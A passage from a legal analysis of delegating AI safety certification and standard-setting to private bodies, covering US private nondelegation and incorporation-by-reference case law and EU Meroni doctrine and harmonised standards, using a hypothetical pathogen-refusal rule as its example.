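A statute might forbid the release of any model above a stated level of biological capability unless a private auditor certifies that it follows the pathogen rule. If the auditor tests a new model, finds a way around its refusals and withholds the certificate, the developer can appeal to the federal AI office, but the model stays off the market during the appeal.

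Refusing a developer a certificate can reasonably be distinguished from FINRA's attempt to expel Alpine. Expulsion would have ended an existing business. A developer without a certificate can keep selling its older models, fix the fault and apply again. If the law allows several auditors to compete, it can also apply to another. Congress, not the auditor, has banned uncertified models. In that respect the auditor resembles the Chicago neighbours who could lift the city's ban on billboards.

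But the comparison is much closer for a start-up with a single model, which may have borrowed heavily to train it and have nothing else to sell. Delay hurts larger developers too. Open models are only a few months behind, so a developer that wins its appeal after six months may find that few people still want its model. Under the D.C. Circuit's reasoning, a court should ask how the refusal would affect this particular developer before an official could review that refusal. Refusing to renew a certificate for a model already on sale would be even closer to expulsion, since the developer would lose existing customers.

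How much judgment the auditor exercises also matters. If the agency has fixed the test questions and the passing score, the auditor does little more than count refusals, and the office can check the count quickly. This would resemble the riding-crop case. Real testing usually takes more judgment. Auditors who try to get around a model's safeguards choose their own lines of attack and decide when to stop trying, so two competent auditors could reach different results, and the office can't find out who was right simply by watching a video.

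The safest arrangement would be for the auditor to make a recommendation and the office to issue or refuse the certificate. That should satisfy all three courts, provided the office can reject the recommendation for any good reason. If the office can't review every model, Congress could let auditors grant certificates on their own but require the office to confirm each refusal, so that a public body would always decide before a developer lost anything.

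That compromise has a serious gap. When an auditor wrongly certifies a dangerous model, the developer has no reason to appeal, and the people the model endangers may never learn of the mistake. The private nondelegation cases do little to help those people, because companies objecting to private power over their own business brought most of them. The office would need to retest a sample of approved models and have the power to withdraw certificates itself. Duncan's list of the SEC's powers over FINRA is a useful guide, since it includes the power to investigate directly and to take enforcement away from a private body that does it badly.

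### Halting a model in use

A power to halt a deployed model is the hardest case. A halt could cut off hospitals, laboratories and other businesses at once, and the developer might not win them back as customers. If the auditor could halt a model indefinitely before any official looked at the evidence, the order would be close to the expulsion in *Alpine*, and Duncan would object even if the halt were short.

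Waiting can also do irreversible harm. An auditor might discover on a Saturday night that a simple prompt makes a model give detailed help with a pathogen. *Alpine* concerned a brokerage, and the court did not have to weigh the firm's survival against so large a danger. A judge might accept a pause of a few hours that ended automatically unless the agency renewed it, because an official would then review the decision in time to save the business. That argument has a fair chance under the D.C. Circuit's reasoning but a poor one under the Fifth Circuit's.

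Congress could avoid this risk by requiring the AI office to keep an official on call with the power to order a temporary halt, and by letting the auditor send its evidence straight to that person. The auditor would still find the fault, but a public official would decide within the hour whether to order a halt. The developer could have a full hearing in the following days. The statute should create this procedure, because Duncan would not let an agency add it later by rule.

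## Writing private standards into American law by reference

A federal agency that already has power over a subject can incorporate a private rule by reference in its own regulations, without a special statute like the coal or horseracing Acts. Judges rarely object when the agency cites an existing edition. Most of the legal difficulty arises when the private body revises its text.

### How a private edition becomes a federal rule

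The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 directs agencies to use technical standards from voluntary consensus bodies instead of writing their own, unless that would be illegal or impractical. An agency that doesn't use them must explain why to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). OMB's Circular A-119 describes a consensus body as one that is open to interested parties, balances their interests, hears appeals and decides by general agreement. A group of leading AI labs would struggle to show that it balances those interests. An agency could still cite the group's rule, but it could not rely on the Act's preference for consensus standards.

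Suppose a federal AI office has power to regulate AI models and wants edition 3 of the pathogen rule to bind every developer. It first publishes a proposed regulation that cites the edition, with an introduction that summarises the edition and explains how to get it. The Director of the Federal Register gives informal approval if the introduction meets the requirements and otherwise returns the document, under *When will the Director approve a publication* in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations. The public then comments, and the office must answer serious objections before going ahead.

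If the AI office still wants edition 3, it must ask the Director for formal approval at least twenty working days before it submits the final regulation for publication. According to the eCFR, it must also make sure that the Office of the Federal Register has a copy on file. The regulation itself must give the document's title, date, edition and publisher, and tell readers where they can examine it. The Director checks the wording and the access, while the AI office alone judges whether the rule is a good one.

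The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 gave the Secretary of Labor two years to turn existing "national consensus standards" into binding workplace rules without the usual public notice and comment. The new safety agency, OSHA, needed rules quickly, and private bodies had already written many. But those bodies had meant some of their provisions only as advice. When OSHA changed a "should" in one private standard to "shall", the Tenth Circuit refused in 1977 to enforce the result, because the shortcut let OSHA adopt standards but not rewrite them. An agency that wanted to turn the AI industry's voluntary guidance into duties would face a similar problem in rewording advice as requirements, and would be wise to take public comments on the new wording.

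### When the private body issues edition 4

Edition 3 requires a model to refuse at least 95% of the dangerous requests on a test. The AI office adopts it in January. In June the industry body learns that AI agents equipped with biological software can get around the test, so it publishes edition 4, which raises the pass mark to 99% and adds a separate test for such agents. One developer's model scores 96%, which meets the pass mark in edition 3 but not the one in edition 4.

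If the regulation cites edition 3, the incorporation is static. The developer still complies with the law in June, and will continue to comply unless the office repeats the procedure and adopts edition 4. If the regulation cites "the current edition", the incorporation is dynamic, and the developer starts breaking the law on the day edition 4 takes effect, even though no official has decided that 99% is the right figure.

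Federal agencies normally have to use the static form. The Code of Federal Regulations (2018) limits an incorporation by reference to the edition the Director approved and excludes later revisions. This keeps the decision in public hands, but the law goes out of date, and an outdated safety test can do real harm. If the questions in edition 3 leaked, developers could train their models to refuse those questions and little else, and the models would still count as safe under the law.

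Dynamic incorporation keeps the law current by giving each new edition of a standard legal force without a new public decision. In the telephone case, the FCC received new figures every quarter and could revise them before they bound anyone. Under a dynamic rule, the AI office would decide only once, and edition 4 might barely resemble the text it approved.

A determined group can also capture the vote on a new edition. In 1980, steel producers wanted to defeat a proposal to allow plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, in the National Electrical Code. They recruited about 230 people to attend the annual meeting of the National Fire Protection Association, which writes the code, and won by 394 votes to 390. In *Allied Tube* (1988), the Supreme Court upheld an antitrust verdict against one of the producers. If states had adopted every new edition automatically, the association's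 vote would have decided the law on plastic conduit years before any court ruled.

Agencies can shorten the delay without giving up the decision. For an uncontroversial update, an agency can publish a "direct final rule", which takes effect unless someone files a serious objection. That would rarely work for the pathogen rule, because any change that hurt one group of developers would draw objections. An agency can also let firms follow edition 4 instead of edition 3. OSHA has long declined to penalise employers who follow a newer edition that protects workers equally well. This frees careful developers from an obsolete test, but a developer that prefers the weaker edition can still use it.

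Congress can instead require a decision on each revision. A federal energy statute, for example, requires the Secretary of Energy to decide whether to adopt revisions to a private standard. An AI statute could give the office thirty days to accept or reject each new edition. The office could also write the pass mark into its own regulation and take only the testing method from the private document. The industry body would then have much less to gain from a revision, since it could not raise the pass mark to make compliance harder for its rivals.

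### The actuaries' standards

The leading recent dispute over automatic updating concerns Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes that the states and the federal government jointly fund. Most states pay private insurers a monthly premium for each patient. The federal government reimburses part of the premium only if it is "actuarially sound", meaning roughly that it covers the insurer's reasonable costs. In 2002 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a rule requiring an actuary to certify each premium under the practice standards of a private organisation, the Actuarial Standards Board, but the rule did not specify which edition of the standards to follow.

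In 2010 Congress imposed a tax on health insurers but exempted governments. In 2015 the Board published a standard under which a sound premium must cover the insurer's taxes. Texas and five other states sued, arguing that a private board had made them pay a tax from which Congress had exempted them. A district court ordered the federal government to pay them more than $479 million.

In *Texas v. Rettig* (2021), Judge Haynes, writing for a Fifth Circuit panel, reversed that judgment. She held that HHS had not delegated anything. She reasoned that an agency may make its approval depend on an outsider's finding if the finding is reasonably connected to the agency's decision, and that actuaries are experts on actuarial soundness. She noted that agencies had incorporated more than 1,200 private standards, and she agreed with the government that HHS could have written the Board's standards into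 its own regulation.

Haynes also held that the arrangement would be lawful even if HHS had delegated some power, because the Board was subordinate to the agency. HHS had reviewed and accepted the Board's standards, HHS actuaries examined each contract, and a dissatisfied state could petition HHS to amend or repeal the rule.

In *Texas v. Rettig* (2021), the full Fifth Circuit declined by eleven votes to five to rehear the case. Judge Ho wrote a dissent for the five, who included Judge Duncan. He did not object to the 1,200 standards, because in his view the agencies involved had approved fixed texts that already existed. But he said HHS had given the Board "a blank check". If HHS disliked a new standard, it could only amend or repeal its own rule. Ho argued that this power could not count as review, because an agency can always repeal a delegation, so no delegation would ever be unlawful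 if it did. He also objected that Congress had never authorised HHS to share its power, and that HHS would never see a contract if an actuary refused to certify it.

Ho has the better argument on updating. HHS could not have copied the 2015 standard into its 2002 rule, because the standard did not exist yet. His complaint about actuaries who refuse to certify is weaker. In 1939 the Supreme Court allowed tobacco growers to block a federal regulation by vote, although in that case Congress itself had given them that power.

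But Haynes reasonably found that sound premiums had always had to cover taxes, so the 2015 standard created no new duty. If she was right, the case is a poor test of dynamic incorporation, because the Board had only repeated what HHS already required. She could also cite a decision that let a federal agency rely on generally accepted accounting principles, which accountants revise.

The Supreme Court declined to hear the states' appeal in *Texas v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue*. Justice Alito (2022), joined by Justices Thomas and Gorsuch, agreed only "reluctantly". He wrote that a private group had made "essentially a legislative determination" that cost the states hundreds of millions of dollars. Congress's repeal of the tax in 2020 counted against taking the case, as did the possibility that the states had sued too late to challenge a rule from 2002. He thought the Court should take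 up the issue if the Board's decisions had any future effect.

Alito's statement is not a precedent, and the Court needs four votes to take a case. But Ho's side has had a better argument since the telephone decision. Justice Kagan upheld the FCC's arrangement because private figures could not take effect without the agency's approval, and HHS did not approve the Board's new standards individually. An AI office should therefore be wary of a rule that requires auditors to follow "the current standards" of a private board, even though the Fifth Circuit upheld similar wording.

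### What state constitutions require

A state that adopted the pathogen rule would have to comply with its own constitution as well as the Fourteenth Amendment. State AI statutes have begun to cite outside standards, so these limits matter in practice.

Texas has perhaps the fullest test of any state for delegations to private bodies. In the 1990s its legislature let cotton growers set up a private foundation to wipe out the boll weevil, a beetle that eats cotton. The foundation could charge growers for the work and enter their land. In *Texas Boll Weevil Eradication Foundation v. Lewellen* (1997), the Texas Supreme Court struck down the delegation under the separation-of-powers clause of the state constitution.

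A Texas court first asks whether a private body has received legislative power. Texas Attorney General Paxton's *KP-0133* says this power includes setting public policy, filling in the details of a law, making rules to apply it, and determining the conditions under which an existing law operates. The last item goes further than federal law, which treated the tobacco growers' vote as a condition rather than a delegation. The legislature could argue that it had made the policy itself if it adopted only edition 3, but if it adopted future editions too, the industry body would be filling in the details of the law.

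The court then weighs eight factors. The table applies them to a Texas statute that automatically makes every new edition of the pathogen rule binding.

| Factor | Pathogen rule with automatic updates |
|---|---|
| Does a state agency or another branch of government meaningfully review the body's actions? | No |
| Does the body adequately represent the people its actions affect? | Doubtful, if small or open-weight developers have no vote |
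| Does it only make rules, or also apply them to individuals? | It only makes rules, which helps |
| Does it have a financial or personal interest that may conflict with its public role? | Yes, because its members compete with other developers |
| Can it define crimes or impose criminal penalties? | Yes, if breaking the rule is a crime |
| Is its power narrow in duration, extent and subject? | The subject is narrow, but the power has no end date |
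| Does it have special qualifications? | Yes |
| Has the legislature given it sufficient standards? | Depends on how precisely the statute defines the harm |

The statute would probably fail, mainly because nobody reviews the new editions and those who write them compete with the firms they regulate. But no single factor decides a case. In a separate opinion in *Texas Boll Weevil Eradication Foundation, Inc. v. Lewellen* (reproduced by Cetient), one justice called the foundation "little more than a posse" and stressed that the fault lay in the combination of private management, broad standards and weak public supervision.

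The test gives some credit for expertise, but that did not save the poultry code. It is also less predictable than the federal requirement of agency control. According to an opinion from the Texas Attorney General, the court applied the same test in *FM Properties* (2000) and also struck down a statute that let large landowners outside Austin set up zones under their own water-quality plans and avoid some of the city's rules. A state drafter would do best to require a state agency to approve each edition, which would help satisfy the first factor and make the conflict of interest less dangerous.

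### When practising dentists run the state board

A state can satisfy its own constitution and still expose its rule-makers to federal antitrust law. States are immune from antitrust suits when they regulate, but private parties can share that immunity only if the state has clearly stated a policy of limiting competition and actively supervises how they carry it out.

In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the Supreme Court decided whether an official state board needed that supervision too. Six of the board's eight members were practising dentists elected by other dentists. After dentists complained that cheaper competitors were whitening teeth, the board sent at least 47 letters telling people without dental licences to stop. It had not made a rule against unlicensed whitening or gone to court. The competitors left the market, and the FTC charged the board with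 an antitrust violation.

Justice Kennedy, writing for six justices, held that a state must actively supervise a board if active market participants hold a controlling number of its seats. The supervisor must review the substance of a decision, not just the procedure, must be able to veto or change it, and can't participate in the same market. Justice Alito dissented, joined by Justices Scalia and Thomas. He thought the board's status as a state agency should have settled the case, and warned that courts would have trouble deciding how many practising members amounted to control.

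This test is stricter than the constitutional one in one respect. Under the telephone decision, a federal agency may approve every private proposal as long as it has the power to refuse. Kennedy held that a state must actually make a decision, and that its potential to supervise is not enough. Suppose a state created an AI safety board, gave most of its seats to executives of leading labs, and required an official to approve the board's orders. If the official signed an order against an open-weight developer without reading it, the approval might satisfy a constitutional test like Kagan's but would not protect the board from an antitrust suit.

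Losing immunity does not void the state's law. The developer would still have to prove that the order violated antitrust law. But executives might be reluctant to serve if they could face such a suit. A state that wants their expertise can avoid the problem by putting them in a minority on the board or limiting them to an advisory role.

### Who may publish a standard that has become law

Many standards bodies sell their standards, so when one becomes law, people may have to pay a private publisher to read their legal duties. A petition asked the Office of the Federal Register to define the requirement that incorporated documents be "reasonably available". In *Incorporation by Reference* (2014), the Office declined and instead required agencies to explain in each rule how people could obtain the text. A publisher may therefore still charge a fee. European law has had a similar dispute about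 access.

American courts have increasingly sided with people who post the standards online. Peter Veeck, who ran a non-commercial website about north Texas, had trouble finding copies of local building codes, so he paid $72 for the model code that the towns of Anna and Savoy had adopted. He posted it as the towns' law, and the publisher accused him of copyright infringement. Judge Jones (2002), in *Veeck v. Southern Building Code Congress International, Inc.*, held for the full Fifth Circuit that once a government enacts a model code, anyone may copy it as law, though the publisher keeps its copyright in the text as a model code.

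Jones did not extend this to every document that a law mentions. She distinguished a guide to used-car prices that New York required insurers to consult, and the American Medical Association's billing codes. Both were written for other purposes, whereas a model code is written only to become law. If the industry body drafted the pathogen rule for legislatures to adopt, *Veeck* would apply fairly directly. If developers had used the rule voluntarily for years before an agency cited it, the body would have a better claim to its copyright.

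Other courts have relied on fair use, which allows some copying of a work that is still under copyright. In *American Society for Testing and Materials v. Public.Resource.Org, Inc* (2023), the D.C. Circuit let a non-profit group post incorporated standards for non-commercial use. In April 2026, Judge Restrepo reached a similar result in *American Society for Testing & Materials v. UpCodes, Inc* (2026) for UpCodes, a for-profit company that gives free access to building codes and charges for extra tools. It had posted ten steel and aluminium standards that Philadelphia's building code incorporated through another private code.

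Restrepo reasoned that the publisher sells its standards as current best practice, while UpCodes posts them to show what the law is. He also let UpCodes copy parts that were not binding, such as a table builders need to find the minimum wall thickness of a steel pipe. The U.S. Copyright Office lists the ruling as preliminary. The Third Circuit held only that UpCodes was likely to win, and it wanted more evidence about the publisher's losses.

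Those losses are the main argument on the other side. The publisher, ASTM, earns about 70% of its revenue by selling standards. The Copyright Alliance, an advocacy group for copyright owners, argues that ASTM could not pay for years of expert work without those sales. Restrepo took the concern seriously but noted that ASTM had already replaced nine of the ten standards, and that sales of the old versions had fallen after the updates. Static incorporation partly protects publishers because the free copy is often out of date. Under dynamic incorporation, the current edition would always be law, and free copies would compete with the edition that customers most want to buy.

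Lost sales would matter less to a body that leading AI labs fund. Its bigger problem would be keeping its tests secret. A test for the pathogen rule might contain hundreds of dangerous requests, and publishing them would let developers train their models to pass it. Some of the requests could also give attackers useful ideas. Yet an agency that incorporated the whole test would have to put a copy on file and explain how people could obtain it.

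The AI office could incorporate a public document that sets out the categories of dangerous request, the testing method and the pass mark, and keep the individual questions confidential. But if the industry body wrote the questions, it could make the test harder without issuing a new edition, and the same model might score 96% in January and 80% in June. The office would need to approve each new set of questions. Otherwise the private body could keep changing what developers had to do while the text of the regulation stayed the same.

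## European Union law on outside bodies and harmonised standards

Much of EU product law depends on private standards. The legislature sets a broad requirement, for example that toys must not endanger children, and private organisations write the detailed specifications that most manufacturers follow to meet it. Yet a rule of EU law that comes from a 1950s dispute over scrap metal seems to stop outside bodies from making policy choices.

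### The scrap levy

The European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the EU, wanted steelmakers to have enough scrap at a stable price. Imported scrap cost more than local scrap, so companies paid a levy on the scrap they bought, which subsidised imports. The High Authority, the Community's executive and the predecessor of the European Commission, left two bodies to run the scheme, both set up by the steel industry under Belgian private law. These bodies calculated how much each company owed and estimated the purchases of any company that did not declare them.

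In October 1956 the High Authority ordered Meroni, an Italian steelmaker, to pay what outside bodies said it owed. The order stated a total but did not explain it. Meroni sued, and the High Authority told the Community's Court of Justice that it accepted the bodies' figures as given and could add nothing to them. The Court annulled the order in *Meroni & Co. v. The High Authority* (1958).

The Court objected that the bodies had more freedom than the High Authority would have had if it had run the scheme itself. The High Authority would have had to give reasons, publish certain information and defend its decisions in court. The Brussels bodies had none of these duties. The Court also had no jurisdiction over what they did (Sven Giegold, *Assessment ECJ Case C-270/12 and relevance for the SRM*, 2014).

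It also objected to the kind of power they held. The Court contrasted "clearly defined executive powers", which a court can check strictly against objective criteria, with a "wide margin of discretion" that may amount to making economic policy, in a passage that Patrin (2021) lists among the judgment's key paragraphs. Delegating executive powers changes little, because the delegate only carries out what someone else has decided. But delegating wide discretion transfers responsibility, because it "replaces the choices of the delegator by the choices of the delegate". Under this distinction, a body may multiply a company's tonnage by a fixed rate but may not decide how heavily to subsidise imports.

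The Court based this limit on the treaty's division of power among several institutions. It treated that balance as a guarantee for the companies the treaty governed, and reasoned that the guarantee would mean little if an institution could pass its discretion to a body the treaty had not created. Its reasoning did not depend on the fact that steelmakers ran the two bodies and might favour themselves.

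The High Authority had some control over the bodies, because its representative could make any of their decisions subject to the High Authority's approval. Giegold's assessment therefore slightly overstates the point when it adds that the High Authority had no control. But the Court held that a power to refuse approval was not enough to keep the delegation within bounds. Under the American subordination test, by contrast, a private proposal may generally become law if a public agency was free to refuse it.

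### From private bodies to EU agencies

Patrin's *Meroni Behind the Scenes* (2021) calls the judgment one of the most controversial in EU law and notes that it has set the conditions for delegation for over sixty years. Most of the controversy has concerned public agencies, which the Court was not discussing in 1958.

A second case, *Romano* (1981), seemed to limit agencies further. A committee of national officials had decided which exchange rate pension offices should use for people who had worked in more than one country. Mr Romano, who had worked in Italy and Belgium, lost money as a result. The Court held that the Council, which represents national governments, could not empower such a committee to adopt acts with the force of law, so the committee could only advise pension offices.

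A 2012 regulation let the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), an EU agency, temporarily restrict short selling, in which a trader sells borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back more cheaply. The United Kingdom challenged this power as too broad under *Meroni* and too legislative under *Romano*, as Solicitors Journal's *Super-agencies and the regulation of financial markets* explains.

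The Court of Justice rejected the challenge in *United Kingdom v Parliament and Council* (2014). ESMA could act only if a threat to financial markets crossed borders and national authorities had not dealt with it adequately. It had to consult other bodies first, and its measures lapsed after three months unless it renewed them. ESMA still had to judge whether a threat was serious enough, but the Court thought these conditions limited its judgment enough. The treaties had also changed after *Romano*. Since 2009 they have expressly allowed people to challenge EU agencies' acts in court, which would make little sense if agencies could not adopt binding acts.

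The Court also stressed that the EU legislature had created ESMA, whereas the Brussels scrap bodies were private. This suggests that the *Meroni* limit now fits private bodies better than agencies. Courts can review an agency's acts, its budget comes under public scrutiny, and the legislature can rewrite its mandate. None of this is true of a private association, so both of the 1958 Court's worries still apply to it. But in *Meroni* an executive gave away power that the treaty had assigned to it. If the legislature invites a private body to write a specification that nobody has to follow, it is less obvious that anyone has given away power.

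A more recent case shows how a public decision can keep a delegation lawful. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, drew up the plan under which the Spanish bank Banco Popular was sold in 2017. Investors sued the Board, but in *Commission v SRB* (2024) the Court of Justice held that they had challenged the wrong act, because the plan had no binding effect until the Commission endorsed it. The Commission had to assess the plan's policy choices, and it took responsibility for them by endorsing them. The same reasoning could keep delegation to private standard-setters lawful, provided that the Commission actually assesses their standards.

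### How the Commission turns a standard into legal protection

A harmonised standard is one that a recognised European standardisation organisation writes at the Commission's request to support EU legislation. The European Parliament and the Council set out the procedure for most such standards in *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012). It recognises three organisations: CEN, which covers most fields, CENELEC for electrical engineering, and ETSI for telecommunications.

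Suppose an EU law required developers to prevent their models from giving serious help with biological weapons, and the Commission wanted the pathogen rule to supply the details. The Commission would begin with a formal request stating what the standard must contain and when it is due. It would have to consult the standards organisations and groups representing small firms, consumers and others. A committee of national officials could block the request. CEN and CENELEC would then have a month to accept or refuse, and the Commission could not force them to do the work.

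If the standards organisations accept a request, a technical committee drafts the text. The members of CEN and CENELEC are national standards bodies and committees from 34 European countries, and industry experts do much of the drafting. Under the Regulation, the standard must be "market-driven", rest on consensus and take the public interest into account. The organisations must encourage small businesses, consumer groups and environmental groups to participate, but the Regulation does not give them a vote. Since a 2022 amendment, only representatives of national standards bodies may vote to accept a request or adopt a standard. Companies therefore cannot vote directly, but they may send experts to the committee and lobby their national body.

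The Commission and the organisations would then assess together whether the standard met the request. If it satisfied the legal requirements it was meant to cover, the Commission would have to publish a reference to it "without delay" in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette. The reference identifies the edition of the standard but does not reproduce its text.

Publication creates the presumption of conformity. An authority must presume that a product that meets the standard also meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A developer whose model passed the test in the pathogen rule would not have to prove separately that it had done enough about biological weapons. An authority that disagreed would have to show what was wrong. The presumption is static, because it applies only to the edition that the Commission cited. If CEN and CENELEC later raised the pass mark from 95% to 99%,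 the new edition would create no presumption until the Commission cited it too.

A national government or the European Parliament can make a formal objection if it thinks a standard does not satisfy the law. The Commission must then decide whether to publish the reference, limit it or withdraw it. Withdrawing a reference is harder than publishing one, because the committee of national officials can block a withdrawal but only advises on publication. A company or consumer group cannot make a formal objection itself and has to persuade a government to do so.

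Even a government's objection to a standard may fail. Germany objected that standards for wood flooring and sports surfaces did not properly address harmful emissions. The Commission kept the references to both standards on terms Germany thought inadequate, and in 2019 the General Court, the EU's lower court, dismissed Germany's challenge.

### Voluntary in law, hard to avoid in practice

The Regulation defines a standard, including a harmonised standard, as a specification "with which compliance is not compulsory", and a manufacturer may always show in another way that its product is safe.

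Complying without following a harmonised standard can be expensive. Under the 2009 Toy Safety Directive, a toymaker may check its own product if it follows harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Otherwise, an independent body must examine the toy's design. Inspectors and retailers also know the standard, and anyone who departs from it has to explain why. An AI developer that removed dangerous material from its training data instead of relying on refusals might have a safer model than its rivals, but it would still have to convince an official whose only agreed test measured refusals.

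In *Fra.bo* (2012), the Court of Justice considered the practical effect of a private standard. Fra.bo, an Italian company, made copper fittings for water pipes. The DVGW, a private German association, set standards for such fittings and certified them. German law presumed that certified fittings complied with the rules on water supply. The DVGW changed its standard to require a 3,000-hour test of the rubber seal in hot water, and refused to renew Fra.bo's certificate because the fitting had not passed the test. Fra.bo could still legally sell the fitting in Germany, but almost nobody would buy it without the certificate.

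The treaty bans national measures that restrict imports from other EU countries, and the DVGW argued that the ban did not apply to it because it was not a state. The Court held that the ban did apply, because German law treated certified products as compliant, which in practice restricted the sale of uncertified ones. A private body with that much influence over a market has to justify its standards much as a government would. *Fra.bo* concerned a national association, not CEN, but the presumption of compliance in German law worked in nearly the same way as the one for harmonised standards. The case is a good precedent for a foreign AI developer that cannot sell its model because a national certifier has adopted an unreasonable test.

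EU competition law provides some protection against self-interested rule-makers that *Meroni* does not. In *MOTOE* (2008), the Greek state had given a motoring club that also organised motorcycle races a say over who else could hold them. The club never consented to a rival organiser's events. The Court held that a state may not give a competitor this power without restrictions, obligations and review. If a government let leading labs decide whose models could go on sale, a smaller developer would probably rely on *MOTOE* before *Meroni*.

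### When a private text became part of EU law

*When the technical meets the political*, an article reposted by Johansen, says that until 2016 many people regarded harmonised standards as self-regulation that courts should not review. A court case about cracks in a Dublin youth centre changed that view.

James Elliott Construction had built the centre with crushed stone from Irish Asphalt. The stone contained pyrite, a mineral that can swell, and the floors and ceilings cracked. Elliott paid about €1.5 million for repairs and sued Irish Asphalt. The contract called for stone that met a harmonised standard, so the Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice how to interpret the standard. Irish Asphalt's position raised a difficulty, because the Court interprets EU law and a private organisation had written the standard.

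In *James Elliott* (2016), the Court held that it could interpret the standard because the standard was "part of the law of the Union". It reasoned mainly that the Commission had given the standard legal effects by publishing its reference, and that, although a private body had written the text, the Commission had initiated, managed and monitored the process within limits set by the legislation. Advocate General Campos Sánchez-Bordona, the Court's independent adviser, had described this as a "controlled" delegation of law-making to a private body.

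The Court also said in Elliott's case that the presumption of conformity exists to help products move between countries, and that it did not bind an Irish judge deciding whether stone was fit for its purpose under a contract. A standard can therefore be part of EU law without settling every dispute about the product. A developer that passed the pathogen test could rely on the result in a dispute with a regulator, but the victim of an attack might still be able to sue the developer for negligence under national law.

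The General Court extended this reasoning in *Global Garden Products* (2017). Latvia had banned an Italian manufacturer's lawnmower, and the Commission had found the ban justified. The manufacturer challenged the Commission's decision, partly by disputing which edition of a safety standard applied. The court remarked that a Commission decision to publish a reference to a harmonised standard is a legal act that someone can ask the courts to annul. This remark gives opponents of a standard a public decision to challenge.

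A developer may find it hard to challenge the Commission's citation of a standard directly. A company usually has two months to sue and must show that the decision directly concerns it. The Commission could answer that a developer remains free to ignore the standard. A developer that missed the deadline might still argue in a national court that the citation was invalid, and ask that court to refer the question to the EU courts in Luxembourg. Meroni similarly attacked the general rules of the scrap scheme in its 1956 lawsuit by challenging the order to pay.

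### Law that people could not read

If a standard is part of the law, people may expect to read it for free. The Court of Justice first addressed this problem in *Stichting Rookpreventie Jeugd* (2022), a case about cigarettes.

An EU directive limits the tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide that a cigarette may emit, and requires laboratories to measure them using standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a private body. The ISO method uses a smoking machine. Cigarette filters have tiny holes that let in air and dilute the smoke. Smokers cover many of these holes with their fingers and lips, but the machine leaves them open, so it records lower emissions. A Dutch foundation that campaigns against youth smoking asked the authorities to stop the sale of cigarettes that exceeded the limits in real use. The authorities refused because the cigarettes passed the ISO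 test.

The standards were not in the Official Journal, and anyone who wanted to read them had to pay. The Court held that a law may refer to private standards without publishing them, but that such standards bind the general public only if the EU has published them in the Official Journal. The authorities therefore could not rely on them against the foundation. The standards did bind cigarette makers, because they could obtain the official text through national standards bodies.

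This result is odd, and it probably matters more for safety rules than for most others. A developer could owe a duty under a paywalled test while the people the test was meant to protect could argue for a stricter one. This gives publishers and regulators a strong reason to make a test public, although developers would find it easier to train models for a published list of dangerous requests.

The foundation also complained that the tobacco industry had helped ISO write the method. The Court did not accept that this made the directive invalid. An international treaty on tobacco control requires governments to protect their policies from the industry's commercial interests, but it does not ban all industry involvement in making rules.

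The next case concerned public access to harmonised standards. In 2018, Public.Resource.Org, the American non-profit that later won the right to post ASTM's standards, and an Irish group, Right to Know, asked the Commission for copies of four standards on toys and on nickel in consumer goods. According to Verfassungsblog (2024), the Commission refused because CEN held the copyright and no public interest outweighed it, and the General Court upheld the refusal in 2021.

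The Court of Justice reversed that judgment in *Public.Resource.Org v Commission* (2024) and annulled the refusal. EU law on access to documents protects commercial interests unless an "overriding public interest" favours disclosure. The Court found such an interest in the rule of law, because people must be able to learn what the law requires and check whether others comply. The supposedly voluntary nature of standards did little to help the Commission, because the Court gave weight to the effects of the presumption of conformity. It also noted that compliance with the nickel standard was compulsory, since EU chemicals law requires laboratories to use CEN's test methods.

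*Opinion of Advocate General Medina* (2023) went further than the Court, treating the case as one about copyright as well as the rule of law. CEN-CENELEC's *Copyright protection of harmonized standards not in question* (2024) welcomed the Court's refusal to follow the suggestion that harmonised standards should have no copyright protection. The judgment did leave the copyright in place, but a copyright is worth less if anyone can obtain the text from the Commission. *Is it really all about the money* notes that the standards organisations rely on sales to finance their work. Fortuna's *Court ruling casts doubt on bloc's standards bodies funding* (2024) reported the same concern within days of the ruling.

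The dispute then moved to international standards, which European standards often copy. In September 2024 the Commission agreed to release some standards belonging to ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). In December the two organisations asked the General Court to annul that decision. According to the notice in the Official Journal of the European Union, *Case T-631/24* (2025), they argue that the Commission should have consulted them and considered whether the public interest in harmonised standards extends to international ones, and that it ignored possible harm to international relations.

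Their distinction between the two types of standard is weak where a harmonised standard repeats the international text, because a manufacturer has to meet the same requirement whoever first wrote it. It is stronger where the Commission holds an international document that has no effect in EU law. This matters for AI because ISO and IEC write AI standards too.

### The proposal to replace the Regulation

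In October 2026 the Commission proposed a new Standardisation Regulation to replace the one from 2012. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) lists uncertainty about the legal status of harmonised standards and slow adaptation to software among the problems behind the proposal. The Commission estimates that its measures would cut the average time to write a standard from six years to four (*EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness*, EUbusiness, 2026), but four years is still too long for a test of AI safeguards.

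The proposal would create repositories where anyone could read, for free, standards developed under EU law. It would also clarify the use of common specifications, technical requirements the Commission adopts itself when no suitable standard exists. Companies could rely on interim documents before a full standard was ready, and other organisations could help with urgent or specialised work. Parliament and the Council still have to examine the proposal and may change it.

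Some of these changes would increase public control, and others would make control harder. A common specification is a public decision from start to finish, but an interim document gives a company a legal benefit based on an unfinished text. The Commission should review an interim document at least as carefully as a complete standard if it wants the document to carry public force.

Groups outside industry have focused on who takes part in standard-setting. SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), written with two other associations of small firms, welcomes the proposal's aims but calls for stronger representation of small businesses. In November 2026, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho raised similar concerns about the drafting of AI standards that support the EU's AI Act (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU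 standards for AI*, 2026). *ANEC's position on the Revision of Regulation (EU) 1025/2012*, published by CEN-CENELEC, goes beyond participation. The consumer association argues that standards must follow political decisions and that the Commission should keep final responsibility for whether they comply with EU law.

### Whether harmonised standards breach the *Meroni* limit

ANEC's demand points to a constitutional problem, because the whole system may be unlawful under *Meroni* if the standards organisations make the political decisions.

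1. An EU institution may let an outside body exercise clearly defined executive powers, but not wide discretion over policy.
2. The presumption of conformity gives harmonised standards public force.
3. Writing a harmonised standard can require wide discretion over policy.
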